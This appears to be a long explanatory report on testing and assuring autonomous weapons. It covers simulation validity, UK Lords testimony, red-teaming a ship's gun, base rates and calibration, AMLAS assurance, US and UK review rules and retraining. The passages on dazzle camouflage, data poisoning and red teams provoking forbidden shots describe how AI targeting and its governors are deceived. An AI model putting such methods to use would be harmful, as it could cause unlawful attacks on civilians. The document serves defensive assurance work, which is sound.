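A computer can simulate a million engagements without endangering anyone. If none of them breaks a limit, the upper bound on the rate of violations is three in a million, but only for the simulated gun in the simulated bay. To use this result as evidence about the real gun, the engineers need to show by measurement that the simulation matches live trials, and state the conditions under which the match holds.

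Testers should first choose quantities that affect the limits, such as the distance at which the gun recognises a helicopter, and set the largest difference they will accept between live and simulated results. They then run the same approaches to the gun live and in simulation. The live trials must not have been used to tune the simulator, since otherwise a good match may only show that the tuning worked.

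Suppose the engineers fly 40 helicopter approaches and accept a difference of up to 150 metres between the average distances at which the simulated and real guns recognise the helicopter. The simulated gun averages 1,900 metres and the real gun 1,800, so the simulator passes. But in the four worst live approaches the real gun recognises the helicopter only at 900 metres, while the simulated gun always recognises it at 1,500 metres or more. A forbidden shot is most likely when recognition is late, so the simulator is wrong in the cases that matter most. The engineers should therefore compare the worst results as well as the averages.

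The conditions of the live trials set the envelope. If waves in those trials never exceeded two metres, a simulated result for four-metre waves is an untested prediction. Even inside the envelope, 40 live approaches could easily miss an effect that occurs in fewer than about 7 per cent of approaches. If the simulator omits that effect, even a million simulated runs will not reveal it. The number of live trials therefore limits how much confidence the simulated ones can provide.

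A simulator can be useful without being realistic. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* cites a 2017 study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a low-fidelity simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test. This is encouraging for finding errors in logic and planning, but it is weaker support for simulated tests of a camera, where the missing detail may be what causes the mistake. Reproducing a known bug is also easier than finding a new one.

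### The doubt put to the House of Lords

In March 2023 Charles Ovink, of the UN's disarmament office, told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that it was not clear that there are "any proven effective methods" for testing non-deterministic systems. The committee's report, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), gives his reasons. Such systems may respond differently to the same situation, so two runs of the same test may produce different results. The place where the weapon fights may also differ from the place where engineers tested it, and changes to its data or algorithms may later alter its behaviour.

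Different results from the same test are manageable, because repeated trials can measure how often each result occurs, and the 3/n rule is designed for outcomes that vary by chance. The difference between the test site and the battlefield is much more serious, because no number of trials in the wrong conditions will correct for it. On changes after testing, Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute distinguished a weapon that adjusts to its surroundings in ways its designers have programmed from one that keeps learning. If a weapon did learn during a mission, Boulanin expected that engineers would upload the new information afterwards, then retest and reassess the weapon before anyone used it again.

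Lord Houghton, a former head of the British armed forces, asked Ovink why a minister should not delegate the decision to the system if tests had shown that the risk of a breach was acceptable and experts could understand how the system worked. Ovink answered that this was "a very big 'if'". The test environment for a civilian product can closely resemble the place where people use it, but Ovink asked what test environment could possibly satisfy the committee that a weapon would behave as expected in war.

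Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, told the Lords committee in May that testing an AI component, whose outputs engineers can compare with known correct answers, is different from testing the larger system around it. Gopal Ramchurn, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told the committee that existing test frameworks do not suit AI that works alongside people, and blamed human error for crashes of the British Army's Watchkeeper drones. Trials with an expert at the controls would miss such errors, so trial crews should be as tired and busy as crews in service.

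Jurriaan van Diggelen of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, suggested testing weapons for well-defined tasks and contexts, and said that people should not use an AI whose behaviour they find very unpredictable. This is the most practical of the replies because it lets a commander refuse to use the weapon in conditions the tests did not cover, though the battlefield remains unpredictable. It works only if someone can recognise when conditions no longer match those tested, which is easier for a time window or a patch of sea than for a city.

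General Sir Chris Deverell, a former head of the UK's Joint Forces Command, told the committee in June that compliance with the law was possible in principle, but would take modelling and simulation during design, extensive trials, training, monitoring in use and regular reviews. He also complained that people compare new technology with perfection rather than with what happens now. The choice of benchmark can change how much testing a weapon needs. If trained crews wrongly fire in one trial out of 50, about 150 trials under the same conditions without a wrongful firing would support the claim that the gun makes fewer errors. But an error rate lower than a crew's is not necessarily acceptable, particularly if the gun meets many more civilians than the crew would have.

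The committee's final report concluded that testing against every possible scenario "may be impossible" and called for standards on testing autonomous weapons. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) agreed that AI-enabled weapons need rigorous testing and that tests should cover whole teams of people and machines. It described the Ministry of Defence's existing processes as robust and promised to review its standards and update them as necessary. It gave no error rate or number of trials, so it did not answer Ovink's question about what would satisfy the committee.

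### Testing one capability at a time

It also matters whether testers assess a whole weapon or each of its autonomous functions. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) argues that autonomy is something designers can add to almost any weapon, not a class of weapon. A single drone may plan its path, avoid obstacles and recognise faces by itself. Few people object to the path planning, but using face recognition to choose human targets is deeply controversial, and a single verdict on the drone would hide this difference.

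One proposal is to keep two sets of records. A public international database would list each capability with its intended uses, the programming techniques behind it and its known risks. Developers would also keep a fuller record for each weapon, probably confidential, with 11 entries for every capability. The entries cover the capability's internal parts and outside connections, and the risks at each stage from research to deployment. One entry covers testing, including how the capability interacts with the others.

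In the worked example, the system targets people by face, posture or movement. Testers would ask whether it can tell that a person is wounded or surrendering, whether it takes account of what surrounds the target, and whether it still works when people disguise themselves. They would also ask whether the test data are detailed enough, since more detail takes more time and money. These questions are much more useful to a test team than a general instruction to check that a weapon is reliable, because the team can design particular trials to answer each one.

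The approach doesn't set a pass mark, so a developer could complete all 11 entries and still not know how many trials to run. Testing every combination of capabilities would also defeat the purpose of dividing the weapon into manageable parts, because a weapon with eight autonomous capabilities has 28 pairs of them and 56 groups of three. Testers would have to choose carefully, picking the combinations that could lead to a breach. For example, separate tests of the Zaporizhzhia drone's navigation and target recognition in an open field could have missed the danger of combining them in a city.

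### Trials against an opponent who learns

Ordinary trials measure how often a fault occurs by chance, but an enemy can cause it on purpose. Suppose one drone in 10,000 happens to fly a zigzag that makes the warship's gun miscalculate where its missed shells will land. The captain might accept that rate if the zigzags were accidental. An enemy who notices the pattern can fly every drone that way and repeatedly draw fire into the helicopter corridor.

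Van Diggelen recommended red teaming, in which people outside the development team look for situations the developers did not think of, and warned that an enemy "will try to be unpredictable". For the gun, a useful red team would include drone pilots who have read its design documents, because the enemy may have captured a gun or watched one for months. The pilots should be able to see how the gun responds and try again, because a red team that has to follow a script is only running another ordinary trial.

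Pilots who score points only for reaching the ship will look for ways past the gun, which tests whether the weapon works. To test whether the limits hold, the organisers should also award points for provoking a forbidden shot. They should separately count the lawful shots that the governor blocks, since an enemy can benefit from either mistake.

If the red team succeeds even once, the engineers have a fault to fix. How much a failure shows depends on how hard the team tried, so "Six experienced pilots with full access to the design failed to provoke a forbidden shot in 200 hours" is much more informative than "the gun passed red-team testing." Neither statement gives a violation rate, because the attempts are not a random sample. After a fix, the same pilots should try to defeat it, and a new group should then look for weaknesses the first group missed.

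### Records from use

Lord Hamilton, a member of the Lords committee, asked whether anyone could find out what these weapons are really like without going to war. Calder agreed that, for any system, "the proof of the pudding is in the eating". Testing limits on conduct in war leaves civilians to bear the risk that the limits fail, as interim accreditation would.

The navy can collect part of the record without firing by leaving the gun running in the bay with no ammunition and logging every shot that the controller would have proposed and the governor would have allowed. Real helicopters, gulls and fishing boats would provide the trials. If four rescue helicopters pass each night, 75 nights give 300 encounters, and a clean log supports an error rate below about 1 in 100. The same few pilots may fly most of those trips, so the encounters are not fully independent. The log also contains no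 attack, and a crew that knows the gun is unloaded may watch it less closely.

A record from real engagements includes the enemy's behaviour, but often doesn't show what the weapon hit. Suppose a drone makes 300 strikes and investigators can establish what was hit in only 60 of them, all on lawful targets. The upper bound on the rate of strikes on unlawful targets has to be calculated from those 60, and is about 1 in 20. Even that figure assumes the 60 are typical. If investigators can reach only the strikes near their own lines, where few civilians remain, the record is little evidence about strikes on towns farther away.

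## What if the governor is given false information?

A governor applies its rules to a description of the world that sensors and learned classifiers supply. If the description is wrong, the governor can follow every rule and still permit a forbidden attack. The loitering munition's governor, for example, permits a strike if a vehicle is inside the area, the vehicle is armoured and the ground around it is clear. A builder drives a tracked excavator through the area, and the classifier labels it "armoured vehicle, 0.97". All three conditions appear to hold, so the governor permits the strike. The log contains the same wrong label, so it will show a correct attack on an armoured vehicle.

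### Why half the alarms can be false

An area might contain 1,000 objects, 10 of them hostile. If the weapon's classifier correctly flags 99 per cent of the hostile objects and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it flags on average 9.9 hostile objects (0.99 × 10) and 9.9 others (0.01 × 990). Half of the objects it flags are therefore not hostile, although it labels 99 per cent of all objects correctly.

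With H hostile objects, C civilian ones, a catch rate t and a false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are false is

fC / (fC + tH)

The number of civilian objects therefore matters as much as the false-alarm rate. The table uses the same classifier and 10 hostile objects, and varies only the number of civilian objects.

| Civilian objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
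|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 90 | 9.9 | 0.9 | 8% |
| 990 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 9,990 | 9.9 | 99.9 | 91% |

The top row could describe a test range where engineers set out equal numbers of tanks and lorries. The manufacturer could truthfully report that 99 per cent of the alarms there were correct. In a busy town, as in the bottom row, nine in ten alarms from the same classifier would be false.

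Manufacturers should therefore report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, so that a commander's staff can combine them with an estimate of local traffic. Even these rates may differ from place to place. The 1 per cent false-alarm rate is an average over the civilian objects in the test, which may have been mostly cars and vans. In a district with many excavators and combine harvesters, the rate might be 5 per cent. With 990 civilian objects, about 83 per cent of alarms would then be false.

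Catching every hostile object instead of 99 per cent of them would barely change these figures. A stricter threshold would help more. If it cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent but made the weapon miss 20 per cent of hostile objects, about 11 per cent of alarms in the original example would be false.

In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues adapt a framework from climate science that separates hazards, such as a weapon's faults, from exposure, which includes the civilians within its reach. This separation makes sense because the same weapon becomes more dangerous when its users move it somewhere more crowded.

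### What a score of 0.95 means

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, 95 per cent of the objects it labels "hostile" with a score of 0.95 should be hostile. A governor with a threshold of 0.95 relies on this calibration.

Calibration also depends on the mix of objects. If engineers calibrate a classifier on images half of which show hostile vehicles, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that the vehicle is hostile. Where only one vehicle in 100 is hostile, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 19 to 99, or a probability of about 16 per cent. The governor would permit a shot that is about five times as likely to be wrong as right. To be 95 per cent certain there, it would have to require a score of about 0.9995.

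This correction is easy if engineers know the proportion of hostile vehicles. In war they have to guess it, and a governor designed to be cautious would use the lowest plausible figure. The correction also assumes that each kind of vehicle looks the same in the new place as in the test images.

### When two checks share one fault

A second check can stop some of these errors, but only if it fails for different reasons. The governor therefore has to be independent of the controller. Suppose the controller proposes a forbidden action once in 1,000 engagements, and the governor misses one in 100 forbidden actions. If the faults are independent, a forbidden action gets through in 0.001 × 0.01 of engagements, or one in 100,000.

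Now suppose half of the controller's errors come from a faulty sensor that the governor also uses, and the governor never catches them. These errors get through in 0.0005 of engagements. The governor misses 1% of the other half, which adds 0.0005 × 0.01, or 0.000005. The total is 0.000505, or about one in 2,000, which is roughly fifty times the independent rate.

If p is the controller's error rate, q is the share of ordinary errors that the governor misses, and b is the share of errors with a common cause, the combined rate is

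p × (b + (1 − b) × q)

A better governor reduces only q, and in this example making q ten times smaller still leaves the rate at about one in 2,000. Even a small b matters, because a common cause behind 1 per cent of the controller's errors would double the independent rate to one in 50,000.

Ordinary trials are a slow way to find such a fault. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need about 6,000 engagements without a failure to support a combined failure rate of one in 2,000. A quicker test is to collect 100 forbidden proposals that the controller has made and replay the original sensor data to the governor. If the governor blocks 99 of them, few of these errors have a cause that also misleads the governor, but if it blocks only 50, about half do. The engineers must not clean up the recordings first, because the governor would then catch mistakes that it would miss in the field. The replay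 covers only mistakes that somebody has already found.

### Assuring the classifier with AMLAS

A classifier that supplies information to the governor needs its own assurance evidence. The University of York has a method for producing it called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the first version. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a driverless car's stop-sign detector.

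AMLAS has six stages, each with an argument pattern in Goal Structuring Notation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and reports that a complete case contains 34 items of evidence.

**Scoping.** The team works out what the rest of the system needs from the learned component. When the car is within 80 metres of a stop sign, its detector must detect the sign in 95 per cent of frames. It must also report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. These figures depend on braking distance, the camera's frame rate and the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which might be set by comparison with a careful human driver. For the warship's gun, the team would start from the latest moment at which recognising a helicopter can still prevent the shot.

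The team then turns these needs into measurable requirements that suit a learned model. Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a measure that accounts for missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. The detector must also reach this score in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and when the sign is damaged or partly hidden.

A combined score can hide a dangerous weakness, since a detector might find nearly every sign and still report too many that do not exist. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on one measure, and Paterson and colleagues expect the team to show that 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements. A weapon's assessors should consider misses and false alarms separately, because the two errors endanger different people.

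The image data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the car example, the images come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that do not appear on British roads. Completeness means covering every viable combination of conditions. The levels that Paterson and colleagues list for six features give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 1,728, combinations, including impossible ones. Accuracy depends partly on labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which a model made 30 per cent fewer errors after three eye specialists settled disputed labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote.

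Balance means having enough examples of each class and of other features that matter. Hawkins and colleagues criticise a kidney-failure model because 93.6 per cent of its training data came from men, although doctors would use it for women too. But equal numbers of drones and helicopters in the training images would not match the traffic over the warship's bay, so engineers who balance the data still have to correct the scores for the real proportions.

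When developers train the models, they record why they chose each type of model and training technique, and they test the candidate models on data they have held back. Several may pass, and the team chooses among them by weighing how often each one misses a sign against how often it reports one that isn't there. For the gun, the officers who answer for it should make that choice, not the developers.

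**Verification.** People independent of the developers test the chosen model on images the developers have never used. They look for hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. They can also increase the fog in each image until the detector fails, then compare that level with the fog expected in use. Mathematical proofs can show that small changes to an image will not alter the result, but Paterson and colleagues report that these methods do not yet scale to many of the networks industry uses.

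**Deployment.** Finally, the team installs the model on the real hardware and repeats the tests, because a small onboard computer may store the model's numbers less precisely. Monitoring continues in service, and the system switches to another component or mode if the model stops meeting its requirements. Paterson and colleagues describe a prostate cancer tool whose use revealed a hazard its designers had not identified. The tool could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. A weapon's classifier could similarly label a tank correctly but draw a box that leaves out the civilians sitting on top of it.

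The main strength of AMLAS is that a reviewer can trace a real-world danger to a particular requirement, and then to the images and tests behind it. However, the method takes the system's safety requirements as given, and its 2025 description leaves open how to set precise measures and justify the choice of data. It was written mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to models that learn by trial and error, using a vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and unsafe zones. The car example also includes conditions such as fog but no enemy that can respond when the detector improves, as an army could by repainting its lorries.

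### New places and new paint

Tank detectors can perform much worse on images unlike those they were trained on. In *ST1.0*, Wu, Lian and colleagues trained three types of detector on simulated drone images of tanks, then tested them on a public image set and on pictures from the war in Ukraine. Average precision, which penalises both missed tanks and false detections, fell as the test images came closer to real combat. The best result was 54.5 per cent on the public set and 42.3 per cent on the pictures from Ukraine.

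Realistic simulated images and mixtures of good ones improved the results. Detectors trained on real battlefield photographs might do better, so these scores are not an estimate of how weapons in service would perform. They are still a good reason to reject a safety argument based only on simulated images.

Russian forces in Ukraine are also deliberately changing how their vehicles look. In June 2026, Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks* that they had painted military vehicles in vivid patterns that could hide them from Ukrainian drones. TWZ's *Russian trucks get dazzle paint to throw off AI enabled drones* describes two designs, one striped and one with leaf-like swirls, in white paint that covers even the wheels. It compares them to Russia's earlier practice of laying tyres on aircraft to confuse missiles that match targets against stored images.

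Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the training images. He expects any one pattern to work only briefly, because engineers can retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles. The Russians can then change the paint. His explanation shows why the camouflage could work, but not how often it does. People still fly the battlefield drones remotely, according to Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), so an operator may recognise a striped lorry that the software misses.

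A weapon that misses a painted lorry has failed to work, but it has broken no limit. Retraining the classifier to recognise painted lorries is more dangerous to civilians, because it may learn to associate stripes with military lorries and start to flag a striped recovery truck. Each new pattern puts engineers under pressure to release an update before anyone has verified it. The enemy also has some influence over what the classifier learns, because it paints the vehicles in the new training pictures. Blanchard and colleagues list data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, among the hazards of these weapons, along with inputs designed to fool a model. An enemy could use either to make the weapon attack something it should not.

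### Separate sensors and refusal

A second kind of sensor makes deception harder, because stripes that confuse a daylight camera may not hide the heat of an engine. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) points out that the effect of the paint depends partly on how the drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint also reduces the vehicle's heat signature.

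In the example with 9.9 correct and 9.9 false alarms, suppose a thermal camera confirms 90 per cent of the correct alarms and 5 per cent of the false ones. If the weapon needs both sensors to agree and their errors are independent, only about 5 per cent of the remaining alarms are false. But if half of the original false alarms come from objects that always fool both cameras, such as excavators with hot engines, about 37 per cent of the remaining alarms are false. Engineers should therefore choose a second sensor that tends not to make the same mistakes as the first, even if another model scores better on its own.

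Hawkins and colleagues note that when parts that do not use machine learning provide redundancy, the learned component may not have to achieve as much. The receiver for helicopter identification signals is one such part.

The governor can also block a shot when its information is uncertain. It can do this when the classifier's score is low, but a classifier that must choose between "tank" and "lorry" may give an excavator a high score because it has no third option. The governor therefore needs a separate check on whether the image resembles anything in the training data. Engineers can test this check on objects deliberately left out of training and count how many it lets through.

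If the governor refuses unfamiliar targets, the enemy can protect a vehicle with any unfamiliar paint until the next update. Like the delay after jamming, this drawback is usually easier to accept for a munition near a town than for a ship under attack.

### Can a person catch the mistake?

The remaining remedy is to have a person confirm the identification. A weapon that needs a person to confirm every target before it fires is no longer autonomous in the sense used here. A commander might instead require confirmation only when the identification is uncertain or the area is crowded.

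How much this helps depends on how many false alarms the person rejects. An officer who rejects 80 per cent of the 9.9 false alarms and accepts all the correct identifications reduces the share of false targets from 50 to about 17 per cent. If haste or trust in the machine lowers the rejection rate to 30 per cent, about 41 per cent of the approved targets are false.

People can fail at this task through automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's answer replace their own judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a way to measure it. A person answers first, then sees the machine's advice, and researchers count how often the person abandons a correct answer to follow wrong advice. This separates automation bias from mistakes the person would have made anyway.

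*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses a similar sequence to compare automation bias at the US Military Academy and among the general public. After five practice rounds with clear images and no time pressure, participants identify aircraft in ten scenarios. They give a first answer, receive advice that may be right or wrong, and can then change their answer. The advice comes from either an AI or a human analyst, with high or low confidence. In a control condition, participants receive no advice. The design can therefore distinguish too much trust in a machine from too little.

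A gun's crew would normally see the machine's label before forming an opinion, so results from people who answered before seeing a label may not apply to the crew. The navy could hide the label until the officer has made an identification, as in the experiment. This would make the officer's answer independent of the label, but it would take time.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2008 study in which people relied more on automation when time was short, and a 2022 study in which they relied on it less. The effect may vary with the task. An assurance case therefore cannot rely on a rejection rate from another field, or on the assumption that officers will be more careful because the stakes are higher. The navy would have to measure the rate by planting false alarms in drills, using the crew that will be on watch and allowing only the time it will really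 have.

In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Speed is one concern, and shared information is another. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows a fictional army that monitors a town through a decision support system, and warns that faulty sensor outputs or mislabelled data can make such systems unreliable. An officer who sees only the system's picture and label can repeat its mistake, as can a governor that relies on a shared radar.

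On the warship, the officer could have a camera that does not depend on the gun's radar, and a direct line to the hospital's helicopter controller. If neither is quick enough to use before the gun fires, the engineers should count every false alarm that passes the governor as a shot fired.

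## Who judges the case, and when does it lapse?

The engineers on the warship can count false alarms and measure how often an officer catches them, but reviewers outside the project should decide whether the results are good enough. Their approval covers only the weapon they examined, in the conditions they considered.

### What each reviewer decides

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each treaty party chooses its own reviewers, standard of evidence and form of report, and Article 36 does not require an assurance case. In the UK, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry out the reviews.

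A lawyer reviewing an autonomous weapon needs to know what targets it will select, because the weapon makes part of that choice. With a rifle, the lawyer can largely leave the choice to the soldier. The lawyer can also approve a weapon on conditions, such as use only at sea, which somebody must then add to the weapon's limits.

The United States has not joined the protocol, but it has reviewed weapons under the law of war as a matter of policy since 1974 (Wood and Hamilton, *Winning by the Rules*, 2026). That review establishes whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully. Autonomous weapons also need a senior review under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development. It needs approval again before fielding,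 with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research.

Under the directive, testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also complete each engagement within the time, area and other constraints that its commander intends. If it cannot, it must stop or get more input from an operator. These are requirements on conduct, and they include a fallback action. The directive does not put a number on "sufficient". It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but leaves the thresholds themselves to other documents.

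The warship's gun might not need these officials' approval. The directive exempts weapons that defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, provided an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets. The gun is meant to fire only at uncrewed aircraft, so it would qualify if its crew supervises it. That is debatable, because an officer needs six seconds to stop the gun and it fires in three. The exemption depends on the gun's intended targets, so it could apply even though the gun might hit a rescue helicopter by mistake. The drone that hunts armoured vehicles would need both approvals.

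UK policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, covers all military AI, not just weapons. Under the version the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, senior officers answer for the responsible use of AI in their part of the ministry, project teams assess ethical risks, and riskier projects need higher-level approval. The UK comes closest to requiring an assurance case, because its safety rules already require a safety case for equipment. But a safety case covers accidental harm, so engineers would have to add the legal and command limits as separate claims.

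| Review | Who decides | What they decide | Evidence | Assurance case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Reviewers each state appoints | Whether the law would prohibit the weapon's use | Each state chooses | Not required |
| Directive 3000.09 | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman, twice | Whether the weapon meets Pentagon policy | Verification, realistic tests and a legal review | Not required |
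| JSP 936 | Senior officers, or higher levels for riskier projects | Whether the AI is dependable and its ethical risks acceptable | Risk assessments and assurance throughout the system's life | A safety case, under separate rules |

One assurance case could serve several reviewers. Wood and Hamilton point out that the US legal review, the senior review and the testing programme all draw on the same evidence. A lawyer might read a trial report to learn which vehicles a drone attacks, and a test official might read it for the error rate. If the trial later proved flawed, both could use the structure of the case to see which conclusions depended on it.

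### New orders and a draft law in Washington

In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year. The deadline passed in September, but no updated text appears to have been published, and Wood and Hamilton were still using the 2023 version on 23 September. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the update should tighten the existing definitions. Those definitions determine which weapons go to the senior officials.

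The memorandum also orders agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help keep an assurance case current, since a supplier could not quietly replace a classifier that reviewers had approved. Companies must not be able to disable such systems either, so a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault would have to persuade the government to act.

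The Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting its annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it alone. It would require that people be able to supervise a weapon, end an engagement and take manual control, and that the weapon keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets. The draft also tries to explain the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never had a clear definition.

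The draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it banned autonomy and AI outright only in decisions to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It made the director of operational test and evaluation responsible for checking that weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. In the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting the budget of the director's office by two-thirds, which would leave far fewer people to do the checking.

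The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a bill when it was released. It includes a section on standards for networked autonomous weapons that protect against small drones. The June provisions show what the Senate committee wanted, but they will bind the Pentagon only if they remain in the act the president signs.

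### What a legal reviewer needs from engineers

Lawyers used to review weapons whose software didn't change after entering service. *Compliance by Design II* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, concludes that the legal review of a combat aircraft flown by mission software now depends on whether the software is predictable, explainable and traceable. Engineers can provide evidence of this from simulation logs, bench tests with the real hardware and records of live flights. Runtime assurance also helps, because a reviewer can rely on the limits the monitor enforces.

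The paper treats "in some or all circumstances" as a standard of predictability. In Article 36, the phrase refers to the circumstances in which the law would prohibit a weapon's use. The difference matters because nobody could show that a weapon behaves predictably in *all* circumstances. A reviewer can instead identify the conditions for which the evidence is good and restrict the weapon's use to them.

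Engineers need to sort their results by condition so that a lawyer can use them. The lawyer needs to know how often the armoured-vehicle drone mistakes lorries and buses for tanks in daylight, at dusk and in fog, which version of the software produced each figure, and what the drone does when an enemy jams it. A report that the drone is "98 per cent accurate" is of little use without these details. If the fog results come from only 30 trials, the lawyer can exclude fog and approve the other conditions.

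One of the article's examples is Sidekick, mission software from Collins Aerospace. In February 2026 it flew a YFQ-42A for four hours while an operator on the ground gave it high-level commands. The article argues that keeping the operator in control lets a commander judge distinction and proportionality. The flight showed that the software could carry out commands on that aircraft, but the article describes no targeting decision, so a lawyer would learn little from this example about what the software would propose to attack.

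The US Air Force wants to run different companies' software on the same aircraft through common interfaces. In April 2026 Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ, a test aircraft, switched among three companies' programs during a three-hour flight. Common interfaces make records easier to compare, but they also give reviewers more combinations to assess. Six software suppliers and two types of aircraft make 12 pairings. Evidence from one pairing may not apply to another, since a program may have learned to recognise vehicles through a camera that is mounted at a different angle on the other aircraft. An approval therefore needs to name both the aircraft and the software, and an aircraft that switches to an unapproved program in flight should lose permission to use weapons.

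### Can review keep pace with retraining?

Armies have good reasons to retrain a weapon's classifier on recent data from the battlefield. Wood and Hamilton warn that testing and verifying one version can take longer than developing the next. If a company retrains every two weeks and a review takes eight, it will have produced four newer versions by the time reviewers approve one. If the review starts only when the weapon is ready, reviewers may also find a fault after the company has built several later versions on it.

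Wood and Hamilton, who reject simply cutting reviews, propose that the United States and its NATO allies place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, to advise when a company wants it. Review would then run alongside development. An adviser might notice in the first month that the training images contain no ambulances, while the company can still add some cheaply.

The proposal would probably catch many mistakes of this kind. It is less likely to catch a mistake the company would rather not discuss, because the company decides when to ask for advice. The advisers also should not sign the final approval, since they would be judging the results of their own advice. Advice doesn't shorten the months of trials that a low error rate requires. Wood and Hamilton accept that administrative reform cannot remove the basic difficulty of testing machine learning quickly.

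Recordings can save some of this time. Suppose testers keep the sensor data from 3,000 independent encounters with civilian lorries and replay them to each new version of the classifier. If a version makes no mistakes, the upper bound on its error rate is again 1 in 1,000, and the replay may take an afternoon. The developers must never see these recordings, and if they learn which ones a version failed on, testers need to replace them. The replay also can't show how the classifier would handle vehicles or places that nobody has recorded.

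### What ends a case's validity

An assurance case lapses when something it depends on stops being true. Under Directive 3000.09, an approved weapon may have to go back to the senior officials if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change. Each of these changes affects a different part of the case.

| Change | What it undermines | What restores confidence |
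|---|---|---|
| Update to the governor's software | The proof that the governor blocks forbidden shots | A new proof and new bench tests |
| Retraining the classifier | The measured error rates | Replayed recordings and fresh trials |
| A new theatre | The error rates and the estimate of civilian traffic | Trials with local vehicles and a new estimate |
| New enemy tactics | Assumptions about how targets look and behave | Red-team trials, with narrower limits in the meantime |
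| Learning in the field | The link between the weapon tested and the weapon in use | A return to the last approved version |

Parts of the case can lapse separately. If the classifier is retrained, for example, the proof about the firing deadline still holds, and reviewers can concentrate on the error rates.

The directive requires a new senior review only when a change is substantial enough to take the weapon outside the earlier approval. A series of small changes can add up to a substantial one even if none of them meets that test individually. Suppose each update changes how the classifier labels 1 per cent of vehicles, which officials reasonably regard as minor. After 20 updates, it could label up to 20 per cent of vehicles differently from the approved version. Reviewers should therefore compare each update with the last version they approved as well as with the version immediately before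 the update.

A move to a new theatre is easy to overlook because the weapon stays the same. Heavier civilian traffic there may raise the share of false alarms, but a list of software versions would not show this. The commander has to notice that the new place falls outside the operating envelope. Enemy tactics can also change without warning. If each approval expired, perhaps after 90 days, somebody would at least have to check whether the enemy had changed its tactics, for example by repainting its lorries.

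### Weapons that learn in the field

A weapon that keeps learning after approval may soon behave differently from the one that reviewers examined. A state could try to solve this by reviewing the weapon repeatedly in the field. The legal argument for this is good. Article 36 covers the adoption of new weapons, and the ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews calls for a new review when a state modifies an approved weapon. If learning has changed what the weapon attacks, another review is the natural response.

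The same argument limits what field reviews can permit. Article 36 requires the state to reach its conclusion before it adopts the weapon, so a review has to come between the learning and the next use. Nobody can carry out a review between two strikes on the same flight, so a weapon that changed what it classifies as a target after the first strike would be an unreviewed weapon when it made the second.

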